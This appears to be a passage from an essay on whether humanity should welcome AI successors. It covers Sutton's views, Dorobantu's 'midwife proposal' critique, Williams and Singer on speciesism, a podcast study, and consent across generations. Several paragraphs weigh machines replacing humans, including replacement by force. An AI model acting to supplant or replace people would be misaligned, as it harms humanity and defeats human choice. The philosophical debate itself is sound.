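He is right that kinship can be a choice, as adoption shows. But calling machines our offspring doesn't keep anyone alive or help us predict how the machines would behave. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human and that nobody would happily hand the future to them. Sutton suggested a comparison with Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*, but this is less comforting than it sounds because Neanderthals were mostly our cousins, not our ancestors. They died out about 40,000 years ago, and their lineage survives only as a small percentage of many living people's DNA.

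Sutton answered Patel's worries by saying that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that the present world is bad enough for him to be open to change. Patel replied that Russians who wanted to get rid of the tsar should still have asked what would come next.

### Humans as midwives

Sutton claims that the universe is moving towards designed minds. Even if this were true, it wouldn't make their arrival good, just as being a product of evolution doesn't make tapeworms good, so people need some other reason to value these minds.

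Dorobantu's theological critique, *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (2021), calls the idea behind such claims the "midwife proposal". On this view, the universe tends towards greater intelligence, and humanity's role is to deliver the machines that will spread it. Dorobantu attributes the proposal to Kurzweil and to the scientist James Lovelock, who expected electronic beings to think 10,000 times faster than we do. Lovelock thought they would keep people much as people keep pets, because living things help to cool the planet. Sutton comes close to the midwife proposal when he says that part of humans' role in the universe is to create machines that design new things in turn (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*).

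Dorobantu doubts the science because, if the universe favours intelligence, we should see signs of it elsewhere, and we don't. Kurzweil answers that we happen to be first, though he admits this is very unlikely. Dorobantu finds it more promising to suppose that intelligent life is extremely rare, but a universe that has produced it only once hardly seems to favour it. He also asks what purpose filling the universe with intelligence would serve, and what would happen once machines had done it.

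Christian thinkers have also described humanity as the point at which the universe becomes aware of itself, but they value this awareness because it lets people have a loving relationship with God. Christians believe that God made humans in his image and became one, and Dorobantu takes this to imply that humans, with all their limitations, are "in a way enough". People may hope to become more like God, but the universe doesn't need them to build their own replacement. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) argue that the resemblance exists because Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, including the hope of leaving a frail body for a perfected one.

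A prediction can have religious roots and still be true, and Dorobantu's answer about purpose will persuade only readers who share his faith. His moral objection doesn't depend on that faith. If creating superintelligence were humanity's purpose, people might judge a human life by how much it contributed to that purpose, and consider it wrong to refuse augmentation. He adds that the proposal rests on an unstated assumption that the machines would be conscious, since even its supporters wouldn't want a universe full of intelligence that felt nothing.

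### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Some supporters of succession think people who resist it are biased. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander relays a *Business Insider* report of an argument at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Philosophers normally write "speciesism", by analogy with racism, and most use it in arguments about how people treat animals.

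The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He denied that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. In his view, people value things from within human life, where "she's a human being" is a good enough reason to help someone. Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better off without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left if humans began to debate whether the aliens were right.

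Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the charge of speciesism, replied that people have asked the same question in wars and racial conflicts to demand loyalty to their own group. This objection is serious because, if loyalty to our own group were reason enough, it would also excuse cruelty to animals or to conscious machines.

But people don't need Williams's argument to resist being killed. Alexander also imagines an alien fleet coming to wipe out humanity, and asks whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify resistance, and he would be most willing to accept successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

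Partiality toward humans matters more in a peaceful succession, in which people have fewer and fewer children while conscious machines flourish. A person could reasonably want humans to still exist in a thousand years, much as a Welsh speaker wants people to keep speaking Welsh. They could reasonably work for that too, though it wouldn't justify harming the machines.

### Protector or successor

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' reasoning from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and grouped the reasoning behind them under several questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor.

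On this question, optimists most often said that AI could protect people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some also said that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. Pessimists most often said that AI would make humans obsolete and take their place. A few argued that a world without consciousness would have no value.

Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said about existential risk and found that opponents disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, which accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements. Values accounted for only 11%. Succession may be an exception. One group of optimists and one group of pessimists both expected machines to outlast biological humans, because machines can repair themselves and survive in space. The optimists saw this as life continuing, while the pessimists saw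 it as our replacement, and better forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement. But only a few guests made either argument, and podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts or of the public.

### Choosing for later generations

Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. Stuart Russell raised consent more bluntly in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He mentioned people who think the planet would be better off with AI systems instead of humans, and said, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

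Nobody has held such a vote, and the companies building advanced AI haven't asked the public whether it wants successors. Sutton's call for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people could then choose at most what form it takes.

A majority vote to upload wouldn't give the majority the right to end the human lineage for a minority who wanted human grandchildren. Individual choice would protect the minority better, but it could still lead to a result nobody had chosen. Suppose eight billion unaltered people have just enough children to replace themselves, and in each generation a fifth of the children choose to upload and have no biological children of their own. About 860 million unaltered people would be left after 300 years, or ten generations, and about ten million after 900 years. Each person would have chosen only for herself,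 but the last unaltered people would have far less choice than the first, because they would struggle to keep schools, hospitals and farms going.

Later generations couldn't consent to any of this, and their not complaining would prove little. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that large decisions affect who is born. Descendants who exist only because their ancestors changed themselves can't easily say the change made them worse off, since without it they would never have lived. Someone who edited his descendants' desires could also make sure they approved of what he had done.

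Waiting also has a drawback, because if gradual uploading is a form of survival, everyone who dies before it becomes available loses the chance of a much longer life. But if people wait, their grandchildren can still decide to upload. People born as uploads after the last human bodies were gone could become biological humans, or create any, only if someone had kept the means to do it.
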